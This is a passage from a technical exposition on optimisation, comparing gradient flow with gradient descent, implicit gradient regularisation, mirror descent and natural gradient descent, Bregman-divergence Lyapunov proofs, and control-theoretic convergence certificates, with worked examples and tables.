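The curvature can be substantially negative only in the middle of the path, because the product of the layers is small at the start and the gradient vanishes as the path reaches a global minimum.

In the three-weight example with all weights starting at 0.1, the flow takes 9.0 units of time to bring them to 0.74, after which no curvature on the path is negative. Over that time, the factor exp(∫m) is 33, whereas exp(LT) is about 5 × 10¹¹ with L = 3, the largest curvature on the way to the minimum.

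### From a convergence proof for the flow to one for gradient descent

Elkabetz and Cohen apply this to deep linear networks with a single output and squared loss. They assume whitened inputs (uncorrelated features of equal scale) and labels scaled so that the best linear map has length 1. At initialization, the layers must be exactly balanced, meaning all the conserved quantities are zero. The product of the layers at initialization must have length a between 0 and 0.2 and must not point exactly opposite to the best map.

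Under these assumptions, they prove that the flow reaches a global minimum, compute how long it takes to get within any given distance of the minimum loss, and bound the integral of m along the way. They then choose ε so small that every point within ε of the flow's late positions has nearly the same loss as the flow. The step-size condition keeps gradient descent within ε of the flow until that time, so gradient descent reaches a low loss too. The proof needs balance between layers only along the flow, so it holds even though gradient descent does not preserve that balance exactly.

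A random start satisfies the conditions with probability one if we draw the product from a continuous distribution over sufficiently short vectors and split it evenly among the layers. With at least two inputs, the chance of drawing the one forbidden direction is zero.

Let ν be the cosine of the angle between the initial product and the best map, and let ρ be the larger of 1 and (1 − ν)/(1 + ν). To get within δ ≤ 1 of the minimum loss, the theorem requires

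η ≤ a⁵δ / (n^(17/2) × exp(7n + 6) × ρ^((11n − 5)/2) × ln²(15nρ/(aδ)))

For three layers, a = 0.2, a right angle between the two maps and δ = 0.01, this is about 5 × 10⁻²⁴, and the theorem guarantees success after about 2 × 10²⁶ steps. The theorem is valuable because it proves convergence at all, from a random start and for a network of fixed size. The guaranteed number of steps grows exponentially with depth. Ohad Shamir proved in 2019 that, under mild conditions, exponential growth is unavoidable for linear networks one unit wide, but it is not known whether this is also true here.

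In practice, much larger steps appear to follow the flow. Elkabetz and Cohen trained three-layer networks with 50 units per hidden layer to classify the handwritten digits of MNIST. They compared gradient descent at η = 0.001 with runs whose steps were 2, 5, 10 and 20 times smaller, at equal times t = kη. The loss curves barely differed, and the distance between runs stayed small compared with the distance they had travelled. This held for linear networks, for networks with rectified linear units, which replace negative values by zero, and for convolutional networks. However, the runs with smaller steps only approximate the flow, which cannot be computed exactly, and the experiments covered only simple networks.

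### The flow that gradient descent follows more closely

With larger steps the gap becomes noticeable, and a different flow can describe the algorithm better. Backward error analysis, a method from numerical analysis, looks for a flow whose path runs through the iterates. Start with an unknown correction g:

dx/dt = −∇f(x) + ηg(x)

By Taylor's theorem, the position after time η is

x(η) = x₀ − η∇f + η²g + ½η²∇²f∇f + O(η³)

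where O(η³) stands for terms of order η³ and the last η² term is the acceleration of gradient flow. A gradient step ends at x₀ − η∇f, so the two η² terms must cancel. This gives g = −½∇²f∇f, which equals −¼∇‖∇f‖². The modified flow is therefore gradient flow on a modified loss:

dx/dt = −∇(f + (η/4)‖∇f‖²)

The local error falls from order η² to order η³. Rosca and colleagues extend the expansion by one order, which introduces third derivatives of f.

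Barrett and Dherin (2020), in *Implicit Gradient Regularization*, interpret the extra term as an implicit penalty that finite steps place on large gradients. The penalty is zero at every global minimum of a smooth loss, so it leaves the set of global minima unchanged. But a network with more parameters than it needs has a continuum of minima, and the penalty can change which one the path reaches. They predict that larger steps lead to flatter minima and, because flatter minima often coincide with lower test error, to higher test accuracy.

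Their two-parameter example shows the mechanism. Its simplest form is f = ½(1 − ab)², which is zero wherever ab = 1 and has sharpness a² + b² there. Gradient flow keeps a² − b² constant. One gradient descent step multiplies this difference by exactly 1 − η²(1 − ab)², and the modified flow shrinks it by the same amount to leading order. Since ab = 1 at the end, a smaller difference between a² and b² means a smaller sum, so the minimum is flatter. Starting from a = 2 and b = 0, gradient flow ends at sharpness 4.47, gradient descent with η = 0.1 at 4.42, and gradient descent with η = 0.4 at 3.65.

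Barrett and Dherin then trained five-layer networks on MNIST with step sizes from 0.0005 to 0.5. When test accuracy peaked, the networks trained with larger steps had smaller gradients and higher accuracy. Step size also affects training in other ways, so they added the penalty to the loss explicitly as a control. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the explicit penalty raised the test accuracy of ResNet-18, an 18-layer image classifier, by more than 12%.

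### What later tests found

In *Estimating Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning*, Rudoler, Tan and colleagues (2026) recovered the predicted penalty from training runs without assuming its strength. They measured how far each update departed from the exact gradient flow and fitted a multiple of the penalty's gradient to the departures. The updates must be compared with the flow because every gradient descent update equals −η∇f exactly. Rosca and colleagues found that the modified flow tracks neural network training better than gradient flow does, but that a substantial gap remains.

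It is less clear whether the penalty explains good test accuracy. Most training uses stochastic gradient descent, which computes each gradient on a mini-batch, a small random subset of the data. *On the Origin of Implicit Regularization in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2021) derives the same modified loss for ordinary gradient descent and extends the method to stochastic gradient descent, where the penalty applies to the mini-batch gradients.

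In *Stochastic Training is Not Necessary for Generalization*, Geiping, Goldblum and colleagues (2021) trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and reached 95.7% accuracy with stochastic gradient descent. Gradient descent on the full dataset reached only 75.4%, even though its finite steps carry the penalty that Barrett and Dherin describe. Taking ten times as many steps with a gentler step-size schedule raised this to 87.4%, and capping the length of the gradient raised it to 93.9%. Doubling the step size alone then gave 93.8%, while doubling it and adding the mini-batch penalty explicitly gave 95.5%. The mini-batch penalty therefore added 1.7 percentage points, and most of the original deficit came from difficulties in optimisation.

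*Disentangling the Mechanisms Behind Implicit Regularization in SGD* (2022) reports a larger share for a gradient-norm penalty when comparing small batches with large ones. On four image datasets, the penalty recovered 72–85% of the accuracy lost by moving to large batches. On Tiny-ImageNet, accuracy was 39.6% with small batches, 27.7% with large ones and 37.8% with large ones plus the penalty. Both studies support penalising gradient norms, but they are weaker evidence for the full-dataset penalty, because mini-batch gradients can be large and cancel out, in which case only the mini-batch penalty has any effect. *On the Implicit Bias of Adam* (2023) shows that backward error analysis also applies to other optimisers.

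### The correction on a parabola

On f = ½Sx², the modified loss is ½Sx² + (η/4)S²x², and the modified flow multiplies x by exp(−ηS − ½η²S²) over one step. Gradient descent multiplies it by 1 − ηS. For ηS < 1, a flow that matches gradient descent exactly exists:

dx/dt = (log(1 − ηS)/η)x

Gradient flow keeps the first term of the series log(1 − z) = −z − z²/2 − z³/3 − …, and the modified flow keeps the first two.

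| ηS | Gradient descent multiplies x by | Gradient flow | Modified flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.9512 | 0.95004 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.9048 | 0.9003 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.607 | 0.535 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.407 | 0.271 |
| 1.9 | −0.9 | 0.150 | 0.025 |
| 2.1 | −1.1 | 0.122 | 0.014 |

Doubling ηS from 0.05 to 0.1 multiplies the error of gradient flow by about four and that of the modified flow by about eight, consistent with errors of order η² and η³. In the last two rows, the correction increases the error. Gradient descent overshoots and, at ηS = 2.1, diverges, while the modified flow converges even faster than gradient flow. Adding more terms would not help, because every term of the series is negative. As Rosca and colleagues point out, the series diverges for ηS > 1, and any finite number of its terms still gives a flow along which the loss decreases.

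No other real flow in one dimension can reproduce gradient descent when ηS ≥ 1. If each starting point has a unique solution, two solutions of a one-dimensional equation cannot cross or merge, so they keep their order. This holds even if the velocity varies with time. When ηS > 1, gradient descent multiplies every point by the same negative number, which reverses the order of any two points. When ηS = 1, it sends every point to zero in one step, which would require solutions to merge.

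Rosca and colleagues avoid this obstruction by letting x take complex values. For ηS > 1, the logarithm of the negative number 1 − ηS is log(ηS − 1) + iπ. The imaginary part rotates x half a turn around zero during each step, so x changes sign without passing through the minimum. The real part is negative for ηS < 2 and positive for ηS > 2, so this flow, unlike the real ones, diverges exactly when gradient descent does. A real flow can still describe every second iterate, because two steps multiply x by the positive number (1 − ηS)². Sign changes also matter in neural networks trained at the edge of stability, where the sharpness stays near 2/η and the modified flow fails.

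## Mirror descent and natural gradient descent: two discretisations of one flow

A flow follows the same path whatever coordinates we use. But a forward Euler step moves in a straight line, and a line that is straight in one coordinate system is usually curved in another. Discretising one flow in different coordinates can therefore give different algorithms, such as mirror descent and natural gradient descent. Both suit problems in which ordinary distance is a poor measure of how far the parameters have moved. For example, lowering a probability from 0.51 to 0.50 hardly matters, but lowering it by the same amount from 0.01 to zero makes the outcome impossible.

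### Potential, mirror map and Bregman divergence

Mirror descent, which Arkadi Nemirovski and David Yudin proposed in 1983, starts from a potential ψ, a strictly convex function that the user chooses. Its gradient ∇ψ is the mirror map, which translates a point x into dual coordinates ∇ψ(x). Strict convexity gives different points different dual coordinates, so we can also translate back. Each iteration takes its gradient step in the dual coordinates:

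∇ψ(xₖ₊₁) = ∇ψ(xₖ) − η∇f(xₖ)

When ψ(x) = ½‖x‖², the mirror map leaves x unchanged, and mirror descent is gradient descent. When x is a single positive number and ψ(x) = x log x − x, the mirror map is log x. Each step then subtracts ηf′(xₖ) from log xₖ, which multiplies xₖ by exp(−ηf′(xₖ)) and keeps it positive.

The potential also defines a measure of separation, the Bregman divergence:

D(y, x) = ψ(y) − ψ(x) − ∇ψ(x)·(y − x)

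The divergence D(y, x) is the gap at y between ψ and its tangent plane at x. It is zero when y = x and positive otherwise. For ψ = ½‖x‖² it equals half the squared distance, but in general D(y, x) and D(x, y) differ. The mirror descent step minimises η∇f(xₖ)·x + D(x, xₖ) over x, which we can check by setting the gradient to zero. This minimisation form also handles constraints, because we can restrict x to the allowed points.

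### One flow, two Euler steps

Dividing the update by η and letting η shrink to zero gives the mirror flow in its dual form:

d∇ψ(x)/dt = −∇f(x)

By the chain rule, the left side is ∇²ψ(x)·dx/dt. If the Hessian ∇²ψ is invertible, the same flow has the primal form

dx/dt = −(∇²ψ(x))⁻¹∇f(x)

Forward Euler on the dual form is mirror descent. Forward Euler on the primal form is

xₖ₊₁ = xₖ − η(∇²ψ(xₖ))⁻¹∇f(xₖ)

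This is natural gradient descent, which Shun-ichi Amari popularised in 1998. Amari usually chose the Fisher information as the matrix, which measures how strongly a probability distribution responds to small changes in its parameters. In the example of a single positive number, natural gradient descent multiplies xₖ by 1 − ηf′(xₖ). Mirror descent multiplies it by exp(−ηf′(xₖ)), whose series begins with the same two terms. The two factors nearly agree for small steps, but 1 − ηf′(xₖ) becomes negative when ηf′(xₖ) exceeds 1.

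*Applying statistical learning theory to deep learning* (2023) treats natural gradient descent as an approximation to mirror descent. Replacing D(x, xₖ) in the mirror descent objective with its quadratic approximation ½(x − xₖ)·∇²ψ(xₖ)(x − xₖ) and minimising gives the natural gradient step. Raskutti and Mukherjee proved in *The information geometry of mirror descent* (2013) that mirror descent is exactly natural gradient descent in the dual coordinates.

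The two methods can behave very differently when ψ = f. The dual form becomes d∇f(x)/dt = −∇f(x), so the gradient decays as exp(−t). The primal Euler step is then Newton's method, as Wibisono and Wilson (2015) point out in *On Accelerated Methods in Optimization*. On f(x) = √(1 + x²) with η = 1, Newton's method sends x to −x³, which diverges from any starting point beyond ±1. Mirror descent multiplies the gradient by 1 − η, so with η = 1 it reaches the minimum in one step from any starting point. But that step requires solving ∇f(x) = 0, so Dragomir, Taylor and colleagues (2019) rule out this choice in *Optimal Complexity and Certification of Bregman First-Order Methods*. A useful potential has to fit the problem and still have a mirror map that is easy to invert.

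### Mirror descent freezes the gradient but not the geometry

Gunasekar, Woodworth and Srebro (2020), in *Mirrorless Mirror Descent*, compare the two methods without using dual coordinates at all. They look at the motion within a single step. Natural gradient descent evaluates both factors of the velocity at the start of the step and holds them fixed:

dx/dt = −(∇²ψ(xₖ))⁻¹∇f(xₖ)

Mirror descent holds only the gradient fixed:

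dx/dt = −(∇²ψ(x))⁻¹∇f(xₖ)

This follows from multiplying the second equation by ∇²ψ(x). The left side becomes d∇ψ(x)/dt and the right side becomes the constant −∇f(xₖ), so over a time η the dual coordinates change by exactly −η∇f(xₖ). All of mirror descent's error therefore comes from holding the gradient at its value at xₖ during the step. If the gradient is constant, mirror descent follows the flow exactly for any step size, while natural gradient descent still has an error because the metric ∇²ψ(x) changes during the step.

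This description makes sense for any metric, a positive definite matrix H(x) that assigns the squared length v·H(x)v to a small move v from x. The flow is then dx/dt = −H(x)⁻¹∇f(x). But the dual form exists only if H is the Hessian of some potential, and many metrics are not. If H = ∇²ψ, then the derivatives of its entries are third derivatives of ψ, and the order of differentiation does not matter. This requires

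∂Hᵢⱼ/∂xₖ = ∂Hᵢₖ/∂xⱼ for all i, j and k

where the subscripts now number coordinates. On the whole of space, the condition is also sufficient. Gunasekar and colleagues give the example H(x) = I + xxᵀ, which measures lengths along a bowl-shaped surface of height ½‖x‖². Its entry H₁₁ = 1 + x₁² does not change with x₂, but H₁₂ = x₁x₂ changes with x₁ at the rate x₂, so no potential exists.

Without a potential, there is no mirror map or Bregman divergence. Natural gradient descent still works, since it needs only the inverse of H at the current point. Holding only the gradient fixed during each step still defines a generalised mirror descent, but this requires solving a differential equation that may have no closed-form solution.

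### Two options on the simplex

The probability simplex is the set of vectors with non-negative entries that sum to 1. Its standard potential is the negative entropy ψ(x) = Σxᵢ log xᵢ, whose Bregman divergence on the simplex is the Kullback–Leibler divergence Σyᵢ log(yᵢ/xᵢ). Write gᵢ for the i-th entry of the gradient, which acts as the cost of option i. Minimising ηg·x + D(x, xₖ) over the simplex gives

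new xᵢ = xᵢ exp(−ηgᵢ) / Σⱼ xⱼ exp(−ηgⱼ)

This is the multiplicative weights algorithm, which multiplies each share by a factor that decreases as its cost increases, then rescales the shares to sum to 1.

In the flow, each log xᵢ changes at the rate −gᵢ plus a common amount c, which keeps the total at 1. The changes in the shares must sum to zero, so Σxᵢ(c − gᵢ) = 0, and c is the average cost ḡ = Σxᵢgᵢ. Hence

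dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ(ḡ − gᵢ)

If we define payoff as negative cost, this is the replicator equation of evolutionary biology, in which a type's share of the population grows in proportion to its payoff advantage over the average. Mirror descent discretises this equation as multiplicative weights. Natural gradient descent replaces xᵢ with xᵢ(1 + η(ḡ − gᵢ)).

Suppose two options have initial shares x = (0.5, 0.5) and the gradient is (1, 0) everywhere. The average of the gradient's entries, weighted by x, is initially 0.5, so x₁ initially falls at the rate 0.25. The flow reaches x₁ = 1/(1 + exp(t)) at time t, and one step of mirror descent with step size t gives exactly the same value.

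| Step size η | Mirror descent (and the flow at time η) | Natural gradient descent |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | (0.475, 0.525) | (0.475, 0.525) |
| 1 | (0.269, 0.731) | (0.25, 0.75) |
| 2 | (0.119, 0.881) | (0, 1) |
| 3 | (0.047, 0.953) | (−0.25, 1.25) |

At η = 3, natural gradient descent produces a negative probability. At η = 2, it produces a valid probability vector with one share at exactly zero. That share stays at zero even if the option's cost later drops, because each share changes in proportion to its own size. Repeated steps also drift away from the flow. With η = 1, natural gradient descent squares the first share at each step, taking it from 0.5 to 0.25, 0.0625 and then 0.0039, whereas the flow and mirror descent reach 0.047 at time 3.

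Mirror descent no longer follows the flow exactly when the gradient depends on x, as in games, where each learner's costs depend on what the others do.

### A Bregman divergence as Lyapunov function

For gradient flow on convex functions, the convergence proof used half the squared distance to the minimum. The proof for mirror flow replaces this with D(x*, x(t)), where x* is again a minimiser of the convex function f. Differentiating the definition of D, the two terms containing ∇ψ(x)·dx/dt cancel, which leaves

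dD(x*, x)/dt = −(d∇ψ(x)/dt)·(x* − x) = ∇f(x)·(x* − x) ≤ f* − f(x)

The last step is the tangent-plane inequality. So D(x*, x(t)) never increases. Integrating from 0 to t shows that the total of f − f* over that time is at most D(x*, x₀). The loss itself never rises, because df/dt = −∇f·(∇²ψ)⁻¹∇f ≤ 0, so its final value is no larger than its average. Therefore

f(x(t)) − f* ≤ D(x*, x₀)/t

For ψ = ½‖x‖², this is the earlier bound for gradient flow. On the simplex, the common term c drops out because the coordinates of x* and x have the same sum. If x₀ gives equal shares to n options, D(x*, x₀) is at most log n, which is only about 13.8 for a million options.

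The flow converges exponentially if f is μ-strongly convex relative to ψ, meaning that f − μψ is convex. The derivative of D(x*, x) then has an extra term −μD(x*, x), so the divergence shrinks at least as fast as exp(−μt).

### What the discrete proof adds

For a mirror descent step, the definition of D gives the exact identity

D(x*, xₖ₊₁) = D(x*, xₖ) + η∇f(xₖ)·(x* − xₖ₊₁) − D(xₖ₊₁, xₖ)

In the flow, the gradient and the displacement refer to the same point. Here the gradient comes from the old point and the displacement from the new one, so the proof needs to bound the new loss using information from the old point. Relative smoothness supplies such a bound:

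f(y) ≤ f(x) + ∇f(x)·(y − x) + L·D(y, x)

Lu, Freund and Nesterov (2016) show in *Relatively-Smooth Convex Optimization by First-Order Methods, and Applications* that f is L-smooth relative to ψ exactly when Lψ − f is convex. If both functions have second derivatives, this means the curvature of f in any direction is at most L times that of ψ. Ordinary L-smoothness is the case ψ = ½‖x‖². *Adaptive first-order methods revisited* (2021) credits relative smoothness to Birnbaum and colleagues and says others later rediscovered it independently.

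Combining the identity with convexity and relative smoothness gives

D(x*, xₖ₊₁) ≤ D(x*, xₖ) − η(f(xₖ₊₁) − f*) − (1 − ηL)D(xₖ₊₁, xₖ)

If η ≤ 1/L, the last term cannot raise the divergence. The same inequality with xₖ in place of x* shows that the loss never rises. Adding up k steps then yields

f(xₖ) − f* ≤ D(x*, x₀)/(kη)

which is the flow's bound at time t = kη.

An observation in *Mirror descent algorithms with logarithmic barriers* (De Marchi, Malitsky and Taylor, 2026) explains the condition η ≤ 1/L. A mirror descent step with potential ψ is also an implicit Euler step with potential ψ/η − f, because the unknown gradient ∇f(xₖ₊₁) appears on both sides of the implicit step and cancels. Implicit steps converge on convex functions without any smoothness condition, provided that their potential is convex, and ψ/η − f is convex when η ≤ 1/L.

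With a suitable potential, mirror descent can handle functions whose curvature is unbounded. For example, f(x) = x⁴ has curvature 12x², so no fixed step size makes gradient descent converge from every starting point. From x = 10 it needs η < 0.005, and with η = 0.25 its first step goes to −990. Lu and colleagues use the potential ψ(x) = ¼x⁴ + ½x² for functions of this type, and f is smooth relative to it with L = 4. Mirror descent with η = 1/L = 0.25 then solves xₖ₊₁³ + xₖ₊₁ = xₖ at each step, and its iterates from x = 10 are 2, 1 and 0.68. *Bregman geometry in regular exponential families* (2026) likewise uses the relative smoothness constant to find which step sizes are valid.

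The condition also matters on the simplex, where mirror descent with the negative entropy keeps probabilities positive for every step size but can still fail to converge. For example, with two options, f(x) = 2(x₁ − ½)² has its minimum at equal shares. As a function of x₁, f has curvature 4 and the negative entropy has curvature 1/(x₁(1 − x₁)), which is at least 4, so L = 1. Close to the minimum, each step multiplies the deviation from ½ by about 1 − η. With η = 3 and a start at x₁ = 0.6, the iterates move away from ½ and end up alternating between about 0.07 and 0.93, while the flow from the same point converges to ½.

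The 1/k rate is also essentially the best possible under relative smoothness alone. Dragomir and colleagues construct problems on which every method of this type still has an error of nearly L·D(x*, x₀)/(2N + 1) after N evaluations each of the gradients and the inverse mirror map. They found the pattern through a computer search for worst cases. In these problems, each evaluation reveals at most one new coordinate, and both f and ψ are close to functions with sharp corners. Faster methods therefore require stronger assumptions, such as an L-smooth loss together with a strongly convex potential.

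### When the minimum lies on the boundary

Both bounds are useless if D(x*, x₀) is infinite. This happens when the minimiser x* has a zero coordinate and ψ is a logarithmic barrier such as ψ(x) = −Σ log xᵢ, which grows without limit as any coordinate approaches zero. The flow can still converge. For f(x) = x on the positive numbers with ψ(x) = −log x, the mirror flow from x = 1 is x(t) = 1/(1 + t), which converges to the minimum at zero even though the divergence from zero, used as the Lyapunov function, is infinite throughout.

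A known remedy compares the iterates with a point slightly inside the boundary, at a small fraction δ of the way from x* to x₀. The divergence from this point grows only like log(1/δ), and its loss exceeds f* by at most δ times the initial gap. Taking δ proportional to 1/k gives an error of order log k/k. De Marchi and colleagues give a more direct proof, which never uses the divergence to the solution. For the flow, they track ∇ψ(x)·(x − x*) instead:

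d(∇ψ(x)·(x − x*))/dt ≤ −(f(x) − f*) + dψ(x)/dt

The last term is a nuisance, since ψ can increase without limit as x nears the boundary. They control it with a property of barriers, (∇ψ(x)·v)² ≤ ν v·∇²ψ(x)v for every direction v, where ν equals the number of coordinates in the example −Σ log xᵢ. Setting v = dx/dt turns the right side into −ν df/dt, because v·∇²ψ(x)v = −∇f·dx/dt along the flow. Hence

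dψ(x)/dt ≤ √(−ν df/dt)

The potential can rise quickly only while the loss is falling quickly, and the loss can decrease by only a finite amount. Integrating gives an error at time t of order (log t)/t, with ν/4 as the coefficient of the logarithm.

This argument relies on an exact relation between speed and loss that no longer holds over a finite step. For the algorithms, De Marchi and colleagues bound the corresponding term differently, using the fact that exp(−ψ/ν) is concave, which compares ψ at two separate points. For implicit Euler in the dual coordinates, the coefficient is again ν/4. For mirror descent with η = 1/L, the bound is

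f(xₖ) − f* ≤ (f(x₀) − f* + L(∇ψ(x₀)·(x₀ − x*) + 2ν + ν log k))/(k + 1)

so, relative to L, the coefficient of the logarithm is ν, four times as large. The rate carries over from the flow, but the constant depends on the discretisation. The logarithm itself is unavoidable for implicit steps of constant size: for any number of steps k, they construct a problem with ν = 1 and η = 1 whose error is about (1 + ¼ log k)/k. It does not appear when f is linear and the barrier encodes all the constraints, which is why the example f(x) = x has an error of exactly 1/(1 + t).

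### Mirror flows for optimal control

In optimal control, the unknown is a function, such as a rule for steering a vehicle at every moment, and the loss is the total penalty for the resulting motion. *Mirror Descent for Constrained Stochastic Control Problems* (Sethi and Šiška, 2025) studies systems with random disturbances, controlled by feedback rules that determine each action from the current time and state. The actions must lie in a bounded convex set, and the mirror map keeps them there.

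Sethi and Šiška prove that the total cost never increases along the mirror flow, even though it is generally not convex in the feedback rule. The error falls like 1/t if the Hamiltonian, which combines the immediate cost of an action with its effect on future costs, is convex in the action, and exponentially if the Hamiltonian is strongly convex relative to the potential. In place of convexity of the total cost, their proof uses a formula for the difference in cost between two rules. It again uses a Lyapunov function built from a Bregman divergence.

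They state that these results do not imply convergence of the discretised method. The formula averages over the states visited under one of the two rules, but for a finite step the usual proof needs an average over the states visited under the other. Along the flow, successive rules differ only infinitesimally, so the mismatch does not affect the derivative of the cost. Their experiments with a discretised version indicate convergence, but a proof would also have to account for errors in computing the cost on a grid.

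Feng and Lu (2026), in *Mirror Descent for Deterministic Optimal Control*, prove convergence of a discrete method in an easier setting, where the system has no random disturbances and the control is a schedule fixed in advance instead of a feedback rule. They show that the cost is smooth relative to the potential, with a constant L that depends on bounds for the system's equations. For η ≤ 1/L, the cost never increases, even if it is not convex. Under additional convexity assumptions, the error after n steps relative to any schedule v is at most D(v, x₀)/(nη), where x₀ is the initial schedule and D is the divergence added up over time. If the cost includes τ times the potential, with τ > 0, the error shrinks by a factor of 1 − ητ per step.

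These are the rates the general theory predicts, but the step size may have to be very small. The proof tracks how a change in the control affects the state over the whole period, and its estimate of L grows exponentially with the period's length.

Other problems require more work before discretisation. *Randomized Optimal Switching Problem and Related Mirror Descent Flow* (2026), which concerns when to switch between modes of operation, has to prove that the flow exists on every finite time interval. *Mirror flow for semimartingale optimal transport* (2026) steers a random process towards a prescribed final distribution and discretises its mirror flow with implicit Euler in the dual coordinates.

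## Mirror descent analysed as a feedback system

Someone had to think of using the Bregman divergence as a Lyapunov function for mirror descent, but control engineers have long computed such functions for machines with a partly known component. Lessard, Recht and Packard (2014), in *Analysis and Design of Optimization Algorithms via Integral Quadratic Constraints*, applied the same methods to optimisation, treating the gradient as the partly known component. Their procedure computes a convergence rate from an algorithm and bounds on the curvature of the loss. For mirror descent in continuous time, this approach gives the Bregman divergence again, but finite steps need a separate certificate.

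### The gradient as feedback

A Lur'e system, named after a Soviet engineer who studied such systems in the 1940s, is a known linear system connected in a loop with a nonlinear function. The linear part has a state ξ, which serves as its memory. It receives an input u and produces an output y:

ξₖ₊₁ = Aξₖ + Buₖ, yₖ = Cξₖ, uₖ = ∇f(yₖ)

For gradient descent, the state is the current point, A and C leave it unchanged, and B multiplies the input by −η. For the heavy-ball method, the state holds the last two points, because the next step depends on both. For gradient flow, the linear part is an integrator, dξ/dt = −u.

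The gradient is zero at a minimum, so the linear part must be able to stay at any point without input, which requires A to have an eigenvalue of 1. *Structure, Analysis, and Synthesis of First-Order Algorithms* (2026) develops this kind of requirement into a two-part condition for convergence and a factorisation shared by all convergent first-order algorithms.

### Inequalities in place of the gradient

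Suppose that f is L-smooth and strongly convex with constant m, the usual symbol in control theory for what was μ above. Place the minimum at zero. In one dimension, the graph of the gradient then lies between two lines through the origin with slopes m and L. In any dimension, the gradient u at a point y satisfies

(u − my)·(Ly − u) ≥ 0

This is the sector constraint, which follows from cocoercivity applied to f − (m/2)‖y‖². It confines u to a ball with centre ½(L + m)y and radius ½(L − m)‖y‖.

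The sector constraint is an integral quadratic constraint (IQC), a quadratic inequality in y and u that every gradient in the given class satisfies. The name comes from continuous time, where such constraints involve an integral over the whole trajectory. The analysis replaces the gradient with this inequality, so anything we can prove for all sequences of y and u that satisfy it holds for every loss in the class.

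However, some of these sequences cannot come from any single loss. The sector constraint still holds if the loss changes at every step, as long as the minimum stays in place. Lessard and colleagues exclude many such sequences with the off-by-one constraint, which links consecutive steps:

Σₜ (uₜ − myₜ)·(L(yₜ − yₜ₋₁) − (uₜ − uₜ₋₁)) ≥ 0

The sum runs from step 0 to any later step, with y₋₁ = u₋₁ = 0. Individual terms can be negative, but each is at least qₜ − qₜ₋₁, where qₜ is a non-negative quantity that depends only on f and yₜ. The differences telescope, so the sum cannot be negative. This argument holds only if f is the same at every step.

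### A rate from a small matrix inequality

To certify a rate with the sector constraint, we look for a quadratic function V(ξ) = ξᵀPξ, with P positive definite, and a number λ ≥ 0 such that for all ξ and u

V(Aξ + Bu) − ρ²V(ξ) + λ(u − mCξ)·(LCξ − u) ≤ 0

When u is the gradient, the last term is non-negative, so each step multiplies V by at most ρ². The distance to the minimum after k steps is therefore at most a constant times ρᵏ.

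The left side is a quadratic form in ξ and u, so the condition means that its matrix has no positive eigenvalue. For a fixed ρ, the entries of this matrix are linear in P and λ, so the condition is a linear matrix inequality, which can be solved by semidefinite programming, a branch of convex optimisation. We can then find the smallest ρ that works by trying different values. For the usual algorithms the matrix stays the same size however many parameters the model has, and Lessard and colleagues report that a typical problem takes under 10 milliseconds on a laptop. Drori and Teboulle's method for finding exact worst cases for gradient descent needs a program that grows with the number of steps.

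For gradient descent, P is a single number, which we can set to 1. With m = 1, L = 10 and η = 2/11, the certificate is an identity that can be checked by expanding both sides:

(81/121)‖y‖² − ‖y − (2/11)u‖² = (4/121)(u − y)·(10y − u)

The right side is non-negative by the sector constraint, so each step multiplies the distance to the minimum by at most 9/11. For a general step size, the best choice of λ gives the factor

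max(|1 − ηm|, |1 − ηL|)

The two terms are equal at η = 2/(L + m), where the factor takes its smallest value, (L − m)/(L + m). Parabolas with curvature m or L attain this bound, so replacing the gradient with the sector constraint does not loosen the bound here. The same rate holds for a loss that changes from step to step.

The small-gain theorem, which guarantees stability if the amplification around a loop is small enough, gives a shorter proof. *Optimal Design of Distributed Inexact Gradient Tracking* (2026) uses this theorem to test for convergence rates. For gradient descent it reduces to the triangle inequality. Since u differs from ½(L + m)y by at most ½(L − m)‖y‖,

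‖y − ηu‖ ≤ (|1 − ½η(L + m)| + ½η(L − m))‖y‖

and the bracket equals the maximum above.

Lessard and colleagues found that with the fastest step size, η = 2/(L + m), a relative error of 1% in the gradient can make the iteration unstable once L/m exceeds 100. On a parabola with curvature L, gradients that are 1% too large act like a curvature of 1.01L, and η then exceeds the stability threshold of 2/(1.01L). With η = 1/L, the iteration still converges under much larger errors, but it is slower when the gradients are exact.

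### Why the flow has no step-size limit

For gradient flow, the same V = ‖x‖² satisfies dV/dt = −2x·∇f(x) ≤ −2mV, which gives the familiar rate exp(−mt) without using L. A finite step adds η²‖u‖², and bounding this term requires L.

Hu and Lessard (2017) point out in *Dissipativity Theory for Nesterov's Accelerated Method* that this difference is general. For a given P, the matrix inequality is linear in A and B for a flow but quadratic in them for a discrete algorithm. They suggest that this may be why flows are sometimes easier to analyse by hand.

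The table compares the two bounds for m = 1 and L = 10.

| Step size η | Gradient descent: bound on the factor per step | Flow: bound over the same time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.951 |
| 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.905 |
| 2/11 ≈ 0.182 | 0.818 | 0.834 |
| 0.19 | 0.90 | 0.827 |
| 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.819 |
| 0.21 | 1.10 | 0.811 |

For η up to 2/11, gradient descent has a slightly better bound than the flow, because 1 − η is less than exp(−η). For larger η, the direction with curvature 10 determines gradient descent's bound, while the flow's bound keeps improving.

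### Two nonlinear maps in one loop

Mirror descent adds the mirror map to the loop. Let z = ∇ψ(x) be the dual coordinates, and let ψ* be the convex conjugate of ψ, the function whose gradient translates z back into x. The mirror flow is then

dz/dt = −∇f(∇ψ*(z))

Both ∇f and ∇ψ* are gradients of convex functions, but their composition can violate the sector constraint. For example, let f(x) = ½(x₁² + 9x₂²) and ψ*(z) = ½(6.12z₁² + 7.68z₁z₂ + 3.88z₂²). Both functions have curvatures between 1 and 9 and a minimum at zero. At z = (2.6, −1.8), the inverse mirror map gives x = (9, 3), where the gradient of f is (9, 27). The flow therefore moves z in the direction (−9, −27), which at first takes it farther from zero, although it eventually converges to zero.

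Li, Laib and Lestas (2022), in *Convergence Rate Bounds for the Mirror Descent Method*, keep the maps ∇ψ* and ∇f separate. The linear part feeds z into ∇ψ*, feeds the result x into ∇f, and integrates the negative of that map's output. Each map then satisfies its own sector constraint. Li, Laib and colleagues (2023) extended this analysis in a longer paper with the same main title.

Let the curvature of ψ* lie between a and b, and call κ = (L/m)(b/a) the composite condition number. In computations with L/m = b/a, Li and colleagues found that the sector constraints alone cannot certify convergence once κ reaches 34, although the flow converges for every κ.

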